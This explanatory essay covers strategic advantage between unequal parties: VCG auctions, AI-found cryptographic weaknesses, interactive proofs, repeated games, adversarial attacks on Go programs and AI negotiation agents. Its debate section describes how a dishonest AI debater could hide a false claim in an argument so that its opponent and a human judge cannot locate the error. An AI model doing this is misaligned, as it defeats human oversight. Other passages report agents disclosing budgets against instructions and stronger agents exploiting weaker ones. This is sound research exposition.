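Finding the best allocation is NP-hard when there are hundreds of items and people bid on combinations of them, so an organiser may use a shortcut. Suppose the organiser accepts the highest bid, then the next highest that still fits, and so on, but keeps the VCG formula for payments. Ann now wins both stalls with her bid of 10. If Ben bids 11 instead of 8, he wins the left stall, Cara wins the right, and he still pays 3. Lying therefore raises his gain from 0 to 5. When everyone bids honestly, Ann pays 15 for stalls worth 10 to her, because the others would have had stalls worth 15 without her.

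Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen showed in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) that, for a wide range of problems, replacing the optimal calculation with a practical shortcut means honest bidding is no longer always the best strategy. Their remedy, the second chance mechanism, lets each participant bid honestly and attach an appeal that proposes other bids for the shortcut to try. The mechanism keeps whichever resulting allocation is worth most according to the declared bids. For example, Ben can bid 8 and ask the organiser to try the shortcut as if he had bid 11.

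| Bidder | Honest bids, shortcut only | Honest bids, with Ben's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | wins both stalls, pays 15, loses 5 | wins nothing, pays nothing |
| Ben | wins nothing | wins the left stall, pays 3, gains 5 |
| Cara | wins nothing | wins the right stall, pays 2, gains 5 |

Each of the three bidders gains 5 at the expense of the market, whose income drops from 15 to 5. They all gain because VCG payments make each bidder's profit rise and fall with the total value of the allocation. A clever bidder who finds a better allocation and submits it as an appeal therefore helps the other bidders too.

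Nisan and Ronen call the resulting guarantee feasible truthfulness. As before, let u(m, r) be what a participant gains from message m when the others send r. Let b(r) be the best alternative message the participant knows of against r, if they know one. Honesty, including any appeals, is feasibly dominant if u(honest, r) ≥ u(b(r), r) for every r where b(r) exists. The ordinary dominant-strategy condition compares honesty with every possible message, not only those the participant can find.

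A stronger participant knows better replies to more situations. It may find a false bid that brings a benefit no permitted appeal could, for instance because the false bid changes the results of other participants' appeals. Honesty is then no longer its best choice, though it is still the best choice that everyone else can find. Nisan and Ronen believed that short time limits on appeals would probably keep participants truthful in practice, but they had not tested this. Even a successful test on people would not show whether a much better searcher could find a false bid that beats honesty.

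### Cryptography

Cryptography protects sealed electronic bids and the signatures that authorize blockchain payments, and most of it also assumes that attackers have limited computing power. In RSA, a widely used system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Multiplying two primes is quick, but recovering them from the product takes an enormous amount of computation. Someone who recovered them could forge the key owner's signature. The product has just over 300 digits in a 1024-bit key and more than 600 in a 2048-bit key.

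This is a much better barrier than the one in voting. Cryptographers choose problems that seem hard in nearly every randomly generated case, and a longer key adds little computation for its user and far more for an attacker. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People trust RSA because many able mathematicians have failed to break it, which is weaker evidence about what a more capable attacker could do.

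In 2026, AI began to test that trust. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks found in July on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 6 November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by researchers, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, one involving forged signatures and the other involving attacks on many keys at once. Both weaknesses let attacks succeed with less computation than experts had thought necessary. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch news report, adds that the team attacked no real systems and that modern systems almost always use keys of 2048 bits or more. Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) reports that those longer keys remain secure. The work mainly threatens people who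 have not replaced old keys.

A broader but much less specific announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, newer systems designed to resist quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

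The companies did not name the affected algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Bitcoin's signatures rely on elliptic curves, and that the companies' statement does not make clear whether these are affected. It also quotes a 2 December notice from the US National Security Agency calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". A threat can be significant without being immediate, since an attack that most people cannot carry out today can still be a good reason to replace a system.

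The companies also said that the weaknesses are in the systems' mathematics and have always existed. The affected systems were therefore never as strong as their users believed, and they seemed safe because nobody was known to have found the flaws. For now, the companies and the US government know more about the flaws than other users of the same systems do.

Unlike a voting rule, a cipher has replacements that rest on different mathematics. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that AI had become good at this work at the best possible time, unless it undermines all the hard problems, because the internet was already moving to new algorithms and researchers could test them harder first. The replacements have survived so far. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Martin (2026) reports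 in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper improves the methods a future quantum computer could use to attack them and the other three support their security. The companies say the weaknesses in their joint statement are unrelated to these papers.

### Checking answers from a stronger party

Some of these results are much easier to check than to find. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green points out that the attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up and harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that it proves the theorem people care about.

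Computer scientists have gone further and designed procedures in which a weak verifier can safely use answers from a prover with unlimited computing power. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks questions that a liar cannot answer reliably. Suppose the prover claims that two networks, each a set of numbered points joined by lines, differ in structure, so that no renumbering turns one into the other. Checking every renumbering would take the verifier far too long. One round goes as follows:

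1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, and renumbers its points at random.
2. The verifier sends this copy to the prover and asks which network it came from.
3. The prover answers, and the verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the networks differ in structure, a powerful prover can compare the copy with both and always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, a random copy of one is indistinguishable from a random copy of the other, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. Over 20 rounds, a lying prover's chance of answering correctly every time is less than one in a million. More computing power doesn't improve that chance, because the copy contains no information about the coin flip. The verifier has to keep the coin flips secret and the rounds independent, but doesn't have to assume anything about the prover's abilities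 or motives.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation took. These questions include which player can force a win in many board games.

A referee can also use two powerful programs to check each other. Suppose both have run the same calculation of a million steps and report different results. The referee asks each for the state of the calculation at the halfway point. Their answers show which half contains their first disagreement, and the referee repeats the question on that half. After about 20 questions, the referee has found a single step on which they differ and can carry out that step itself. This works if at least one program is honest, and the referee doesn't need to know which. The dishonest program can be vastly more powerful, provided that the honest one can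 run the original calculation. When the states are too large to send, practical versions use short cryptographic fingerprints of them, so the guarantee again depends on assuming limits to the dishonest program's computing power.

### AI debate and obfuscated arguments

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar contest for supervising AI. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question before a human judge who could not answer it alone. In a recursive debate, one system splits the question into smaller ones and answers each. The other picks an answer to challenge, and they repeat the process on that smaller question until what remains is small enough for the judge to check. The hope is that a dishonest system will have to defend a false answer somewhere, and that an honest opponent will lead the judge to it.

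A dishonest debater can defeat this by splitting the question so that neither side can locate the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and gives testing for prime numbers as an example. Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Quick tests can show B that the number isn't prime without finding a divisor. But to identify the false claim, B would have to find a divisor, and RSA encryption relies on that being hard. If B picks a range at random, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one. The judge could also run the quick test here, but most questions worth debating have no such test.

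This could not happen in the refereed calculation, because the honest program could carry out every step. The 2025 paper addresses the problem by requiring B only to estimate the probability that each of A's answers is right. In the example, B can give A's claim about each range a 99.9% probability of being right. To win, A has to argue successfully that a particular estimate is too high or too low, which it can't do without knowing where the divisor is. But B's estimates also imply that about one of the 1,000 claims is false, which casts serious doubt on the whole argument.

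This result assumes stability, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates do not change the answer to the main question. That is a strong assumption for an argument with a thousand steps that all have to be right. The honest debater also needs computing power comparable to its opponent's. The judge can be far weaker than both, but the guarantee does not cover a person who has no comparably strong and honest AI to argue their side.

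## How a better strategist gains from repeated play under fair rules

In two-player poker, there is a strategy that would let a person at least break even on average against any opponent, but people cannot work out what it is. Poker is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average result that one player can secure and the other can stop them from exceeding. If poker players take turns to deal, they can swap places without changing the game, so the value is the same for both. Since their results must add up to zero, that value is zero.

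In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose at random, with each option equally likely. In poker, it has to specify how often to bet, call or fold with every hand after every possible sequence of bets, far too much for anyone to calculate. But programs can play well enough to beat professionals. Brown and Sandholm (2019) tested Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, against 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million. It played five of them at a time and, over 10,000 hands, won an average of 48 big blinds (a standard opening bet) per thousand hands, with a standard error of 25. Computing its basic strategy took eight days and would have cost about $144 on rented servers. Pluribus played a fixed strategy and did not look for weaknesses in its opponents. The break-even guarantee does not cover six players, so a person might have no safe strategy in that game.

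Go gives a more recent example of the gap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the program KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the handicap was worth about 17 points, and KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Korean commentators still considered the result remarkable, because KataGo had dominated professionals with the same handicap.

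A person can avoid losing a zero-sum game by refusing to play. That is less attractive when both sides could gain.

### Cutting the same cake every day

Suppose Alice and Bob share the chocolate and vanilla cake from the earlier example, with Alice cutting and Bob choosing. Alice values each half at 50, but Bob now values the chocolate at 80 and the vanilla at 20. If Alice separates the flavours, Bob takes the chocolate and gets 80, and she gets 50.

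If Alice knows Bob's tastes, she can use the same trick as before, putting just over 62.5% of the chocolate in one piece. That piece is worth just over 50 to Bob, so he takes it, and Alice keeps a piece worth about 68.75 to her. Bob still gets his guaranteed 50, but he loses the 30 he would otherwise have had above it. Alice gains only 18.75, because the extra chocolate she keeps is worth less to her than to Bob.

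This cut is risky if Alice is only guessing. If Bob valued the chocolate at 60, he would take the other piece and leave her with 31.25. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) showed that repetition removes most of the risk. In its model, an identical cake arrives every day, and Alice makes one straight cut. If Bob always takes the piece he prefers, she learns from each choice which piece is worth more than half to him.

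On the first day, she cuts between the flavours, and Bob takes the chocolate. On the second day, she offers half of the chocolate, and he takes the other piece. On the third, she offers three quarters, and he accepts. She now knows that his point of indifference lies between 50% and 75% of the chocolate. Each further day halves the range, so after eleven days she knows the point to within a tenth of a percent. From then on she gets almost 68.75 a day. With several cuts a day, she can use similar comparisons to map how much Bob values different parts of the cake, as *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (2026) describes.

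Bob can protect himself by becoming less predictable, but occasionally taking the worse piece is not enough. Brânzei and colleagues proved that if Bob's strategy ensures that his average loss from taking worse pieces shrinks towards zero, Alice can still get close to her 68.75 in the long run. To prevent this, Bob has to be willing to accept an average loss that does not shrink towards zero.

They also proved that Bob has a strategy that works against any Alice, even if he knows nothing about her and can't match her skill. Over T days, it secures him an average of at least 1/2 − 1/√T of the cake's value and holds her to little more than half. Over 10,000 days, he gets at least 49 out of 100. In the simplest case, Alice makes the same cut every day and Bob alternates between the left and right pieces. Over two days, each of them receives every part of the cake once, so both average 50, whatever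 their tastes are.

| Alice's daily cut | Bob takes his favourite piece | Bob alternates |
|---|---|---|
| Between the flavours | Bob 80, Alice 50 | Bob 50, Alice 50 |
| Just over 62.5% of the chocolate in one piece | Bob 50, Alice 69 | Bob 50, Alice 50 |

Alternating makes it pointless for Alice to exploit Bob, but it gives him no more cake than he would get if she did. If Alice separates the flavours, he loses 30 a day by alternating. To gain, he has to use alternating as a threat. He could take his favourite piece only when it is worth at least 60 to him, and alternate otherwise. Alice's best reply would be to offer 75% of the chocolate, which gives him 60 and her 62.5. But Brânzei and colleagues proved that Alice can hold Bob to about half, so she can make a threat of her own. Each of them can reliably secure about 50, and what either gets beyond that depends on who gives way.

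### Learning from past rounds

Many people, and many simple programs, neither analyse a repeated game nor make threats. They repeat whatever has worked. A standard way to judge such a learner is by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by doing the same thing in every round. Let m_t be its choice in round t, r_t what the others did, and u its gain, as before. After T rounds:

Regret = max over m of Σ u(m, r_t) − Σ u(m_t, r_t)

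A no-regret learner follows a rule that shrinks its average regret per round to zero, whatever the other players do. This protects the learner well in a two-player zero-sum game, because its average result cannot stay below the value of the game. Brown and Sandholm used a method of this kind to train Pluribus, which played against copies of itself and chose an action more often if that action would have produced better results in earlier play.

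The protection is weaker when the game is not zero-sum. Regret compares the learner's choices with alternatives as if the opponent would have behaved the same way in either case, but a strategic opponent can use early rounds to influence later ones.

Suppose a program can buy an item each day for its owner, who values it at 6 on half the days and 10 on the others. The program must decide whether to buy before it learns the price. It treats the two kinds of day separately, and buys if buying on days of that kind has paid off overall. A seller who charged the same price every day would earn the most at 6. The program would then always buy, and over 150 days the seller would earn 900 and the owner would gain 300.

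A cleverer seller gives the item away for 100 days and then charges 30. On days when the item is worth 10, the program has built up a gain of about 500 and now loses 20 with each purchase, so it keeps buying for all of the remaining 25 or so days of that kind. On days when the item is worth 6, it has built up about 300 and loses 24 each time, so it stops after about 13 purchases. The seller earns about 1,140, and the owner ends up with a small loss. Yet the program has almost no regret, because never buying would have earned nothing and always buying would have earned no more than that.

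A more careful program would also compare its behaviour on high-value and low-value days. If it had stopped buying on both at the same time, its owner would have kept about 240. Mark Braverman and colleagues proved in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) that some no-regret rules protect the buyer from such schemes by limiting the seller's average income to about what the best fixed price would bring.

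*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) found a similar pattern in games generally. Under mild assumptions, a strategist can earn at least about the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. This value is what a player earns by committing to a strategy in advance when the other player makes a best reply to it. In the cake example, Alice's is 68.75. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains that the strategist can earn about this much by playing the committed strategy every round.

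How much more the strategist can get depends on the learning rule:

- A mean-based learner favours whatever has the best average record so far, like the program that kept buying. If it has more than two actions, the strategist can sometimes get strictly more than the Stackelberg value.
- A no-swap-regret learner also checks each action separately, and asks whether it would have done better by replacing that action with another every time it used it. The strategist cannot get more than the Stackelberg value.

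A good learning rule can therefore limit a person's losses, but the strategist keeps the advantage of moving first. Such a rule may even help a strategist that does not yet know which strategy to commit to. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds the strategist needs to find the best commitment grows polynomially with the number of actions against a learner with no swap regret, but exponentially against some mean-based learners. The strategist's advantage is less certain in a larger group, since *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that a strategist facing two or more learners may get less than the Stackelberg value.

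### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When people play repeatedly, they can reward cooperation with cooperation, and for decades researchers thought this mostly helped them reach the outcome of 3 each.

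In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that use repetition for extortion. These fix the relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested several on people. The harshest extortioner starts by defecting and then reacts only to the previous round. If both players cooperated, it cooperates with a probability of 69%. If it defected while the other player cooperated, it cooperates with a probability of 54%. If the other player defected, it always defects. Over a long game, this enforces:

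other player's payoff − 1 = (extortioner's payoff − 1) / 3

If a person always defects, both they and the extortioner get 1. Someone who always cooperates gets about 1.9, and the extortioner gets 3.7, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. For every point the person gains above 1, the extortioner gains three. A person who only wants money should still cooperate every time.

Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students play 60 rounds each for money, without telling them that their opponent was a computer program. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, designed never to earn more than the person on average. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, as the theory predicts. But people cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones, so the harshest extortionate program earned less per round (€0.19) than the most generous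 program (€0.24).

People lost money by resisting. Against the harshest extortioner, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a person about €0.011 per round and the program €0.029. More than half of the participants said in a questionnaire that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

A strategist who understands people therefore has a reason to treat them well, but that reason can disappear when the strategist has other advantages. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one person in each group had the power to replace a partner. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 behaved extortionately. They earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while in the other groups both earned 22.1. The powerful players chose how to behave, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human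 players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people also succeeded at extortion when it was part of an equilibrium of the game. Otherwise, their attempts made cooperation break down.

A bonus for winning can also make extortion profitable. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game itself than generous ones, but a €10 bonus for earning more than their partner made up for the difference. The extortionate players did not become more cooperative when their partners punished them. Developers who train an agent to outperform its rivals, rather than to earn as much as possible, might create the same problem.

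### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A player can be far stronger than people overall and still lose to them because of a specific weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The programs won with a trick rather than by playing Go well. They got KataGo to surround a small group of their stones, then surrounded KataGo's ring. KataGo did not recognize the danger in time and lost the whole ring. People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

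KataGo's developers responded by training it on these ring-shaped positions. The new version beat the original attack, but a retrained attacker could still win. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained an attacker that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo could search very deeply before each move. They also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo's December 2023 version needlessly gave away two stones at a critical moment. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched less deeply, but still deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

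The researchers then tried to build a more robust program through nine rounds of attack and defence. A newly trained attacker beat the resulting program in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. In July 2026, KataGo released stronger networks based on transformers, the architecture behind language models. These networks might still have the weakness, since Tseng and colleagues had built a transformer-based program and beaten it with ring attacks too.

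So a more capable participant may still have exploitable habits. But researchers found this weakness in KataGo by training a program against a fixed copy whose neural network they could consult as often as they liked, not by having people play KataGo and learn from their losses. Shin didn't have that advantage in 2026, and won mostly by avoiding fights and protecting his head start. Someone trading against a private agent in a market usually has no copy to practise on, and the agent's owner can update it after a loss.

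### Language models in repeated games

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports on a prisoner's dilemma tournament that included language models and classical strategies. As games got longer, the models won more often and by larger margins, as one would expect if they were learning about their opponents.

Other models are easy to exploit. In *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), five small open models played 30-round games against the extortionate and generous strategies that Hilbe and colleagues had used on people. Unlike people, the two models trained mainly to follow instructions did little to make extortion unprofitable. They cooperated about as much with extortioners as with generous opponents, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to keep cooperating or cooperate more after its opponent defected.

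Models trained to reason step by step were generally harder to exploit, but their games against extortioners mostly ended in mutual defection. Some calculated the best move for the current round and ignored its effect on later ones. When the researchers added a reminder that the best choice in a single round might not give the highest total, the gap between one such model's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate opponents rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. That model, Qwen3-8B, and the others are small, so the results are more relevant to people who use cheap agents than to judging what leading systems can do.

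The outcome also depends on which models play together. *When Agents Lie* (2026) includes the diner's dilemma, in which a group always splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner is tempted to order something expensive at the others' expense. Claude models in the minority among Llama models earned between 3.1 and 4.0 points more on average than the majority. When Llama models were the minority among Claude models, they earned between 2.6 and 2.8 points less. Claude and GPT models earned the same or almost exactly the same as each other.

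Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found that even six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, were predictable in a version of matching pennies. In this game, one player wins more if both make the same choice, and the other wins more if they differ. A predictable player will lose to an opponent who notices the pattern. In equilibrium, the player who wants to match should choose each option half the time, even if the prize for matching on one option is much larger. But when one matching prize was four times as large as the other, the models chose the option with the larger prize at least 95% of the time. People had done much the same in an earlier experiment. In many of their written explanations, the models worked out the correct probabilities and then gave reasons for picking just one option.

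Foster then gave the models a random-number generator. Haiku and Luna used it in most of their decisions, and an opponent could no longer make a statistically detectable profit from their habits. The other four often ignored the generator when the prizes were unequal, or still chose badly, and an opponent who knew their habits could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

Each of these decisions was a one-off in a fresh conversation, so the opponent had no earlier rounds with that agent to learn from. But copies of the same model tend to share habits. A rival can practise on its own copy of a popular model and use what it learns against someone else's copy, so it gains the advantage of repeated play even if the two sides meet only once.

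## What happens when people bargain through AI agents of unequal quality

In simple haggling, such as over a bicycle, either side can refuse to deal, so each is guaranteed at least what they would have if bargaining failed. Economists call that no-deal outcome the disagreement point. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $30 and the buyer would pay up to $90. Any price in between leaves both better off, but the rules don't determine which price they reach. That depends on how well each side bargains, and AI agents can now bargain for both.

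### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of this on the company's staff in December 2025. For a week, 69 employees in San Francisco, each with $100 to spend, bought and sold personal belongings through agents built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and the answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals without consulting anyone.

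Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had answered a survey. The real market was one of the two that used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to swap the goods.

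Every agent could post and bid on the same terms, but people whose agents ran on Opus did better. The table gives Anthropic's estimates, which compare the same people or items across markets. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
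| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so these are large differences. In the most striking case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. But the price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals.

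Participants also rated the fairness of each deal on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. By then, participants had seen their results from all four markets, so they had far more to compare than a real customer would. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

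Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, but that may be too strong. Participants favored Opus 17 to 11, which is too small a sample to show whether the preference was real. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If those parties were the seller and the buyer, unfairness to Haiku's sellers and unfairness to Haiku's buyers would cancel out in the average. Some participants may also have cared more about clearing out a closet than about three dollars. Still, having a weaker agent cost people money, and the survey did not clearly show that they minded.

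The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the model, trading cheap goods with colleagues. One told Claude that it was important to come across as nice and not as a haggler. All the agents came from one model family. A market of companies trying to maximize profit might produce much larger differences.

### Higher prices and more complicated games

Simulations can cover more models and higher stakes, though without real owners. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models from three developers haggled over 50 real products across electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five different budgets. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost.

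To estimate what a weak agent costs its owner, the researchers first had DeepSeek-R1 play both sides of the deals, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with one received 7% to 14% less. Because the products included property, the average price was over $1.4 million, so an extra 2% came to about $30,000.

The researchers picked DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model because it had done well in the same experiment, so these figures show how large the gap was but not what caused it. In their test of six Qwen models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger models got better deals in both roles, which is better evidence that general capability matters.

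The seller's agent affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling, compared with only 2.6 points depending on which model was buying when GPT-3.5 was the seller. A shopper who pays for a better agent may therefore gain less than a shop that does the same.

Some of the losses came from simple mistakes. Several buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid this, and then agreed to pay more than the list price. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget 11.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

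These models are all old now, but newer work finds similar gaps. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) reports substantial differences between models across more than 110 tasks, from one-to-one haggling to markets with many buyers and sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of supply chain bargaining, found that weaker models made more irrational deals and that the split of the gains depended on which company had developed the agent. Both patterns remained when the researchers rewrote the instructions to be more like those a business would use.

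A better agent might also find deals that help both sides, so the owner of a weak agent could gain from facing a strong one. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton thesis, examined this in three games, in which agents divided up items, negotiated a diplomatic accord, or decided which public projects to pay for. It compared the results with standard definitions of a fair outcome. For the first two games, it used the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. For the bicycle, that would be a price of $60, with a gain of $30 each. In the third game, each participant's fair contribution depended on how much they benefited from the projects.

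A conference paper with the same title, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, covers more than 5,000 games and over 30 models. As agents became more capable, total gains rose, but so did the amount that stronger agents took from weaker ones. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current leading models. Suppose two weak agents gain 40 each when they could have shared 100. If a strong agent replaces one of them, the new pair might find the full 100 but split it 65 to 35. The total rises by 20, but the owner of the remaining weak agent loses 5.

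But more capability did not always help. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably get them better deals, and *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that results did not improve steadily with capability when competition was intense. It is less clear which kinds of negotiation protect the weaker side. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic accords, while Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was more robust to capability gaps than the other two games. In the thesis's preliminary games with more than two agents, the stronger ones sometimes increased their advantage by forming coalitions.

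### Does it matter what people tell their agents?

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), a study from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, found that people whose agents run on the same model can get noticeably different results. Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote a strategy for each role, could test the strategies in simulations as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that rose with their agents' gains. Other people negotiated over the same car themselves.

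All the participants had the same goal, but their agents' results varied at least as much as those of people bargaining for themselves, who most often split the difference. In their slides, Imas and colleagues attribute about 17% of the variation to measured traits of the people who wrote the instructions, and 63% to differences in the text of the instructions. These shares overlap, because people's traits affect what they write. Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk by Imas, summarizes the overall result by saying that who wrote the instructions predicts 73% of the variation. Changing the model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency".

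Project Deal found almost the reverse. The model mattered, and aggressive instructions had no significant effect. Anthropic acknowledges the tension, much of which probably comes from what the two studies counted as an instruction. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining. The aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic allowed for this, the remaining difference was about $1, which could easily have been due to chance. So a tough manner did not seem to help. A high asking price, which is also an instruction, may have helped, unless these sellers simply had better things to sell.

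The interview in Project Deal may also have evened out differences in skill. People chatted with Claude about what they wanted, while the Booth participants had to write a strategy themselves.

Toughness is also a poor measure of how good instructions are. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents designed by people from over 40 countries. Dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share of a deal, but warmth helped more generally. MIT Sloan quotes Vaccaro as saying that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. If toughness wins better prices but makes more negotiations fail, its average effect could be close to zero. Clear instructions may matter more. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of eight models at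 McGill University, in which agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and checking product details had a cost.

The studies' findings also differ on the value of a better model, possibly because their tasks differed. The Booth agents negotiated one price within a known range, which leaves little for a more capable model to discover. The Project Deal agents had to search over 500 listings for a trading partner and judge how much a broken bike might sell for. Researchers could test this explanation by randomly assigning both the model and the instructions in the same market, once for a simple product and once for more varied goods.

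### Could cheap agents narrow older gaps?

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people and companies have an agent at all (availability), how good it is (quality), and how many they can run (quantity). Quality includes reasoning, speed, reliability, and access to tools and private data. These differences can compound. A company with thousands of excellent agents could negotiate with every supplier in an industry at once, while a customer's single basic agent is still talking to the first. Sharp and colleagues add that some people will get more than others out of the same agent, which the Booth study measured. Project Deal varied only quality, so it doesn't show how much a company could gain from running more agents.

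The opposing argument is that bargaining was already very unequal. Some people haggle well or can pay a professional to do it, and others accept the first offer because they dislike haggling. A cheap agent could help the second group most. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students who had taken a semester of negotiation training. Qian and Zhu (2026) compared 216 people with several leading models in a trading game and found that both groups made similar total gains. The models offered concessions that other models usually accepted, while people proposed fairer trades and faced more rejections.

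Sharp and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a widely available agent becomes good enough, because running a model is getting cheaper and, for many tasks, a better model may add less and less. They also cite studies in which AI tools helped less experienced workers most, but that benefit may not carry over to agents that act alone and compete with each other.

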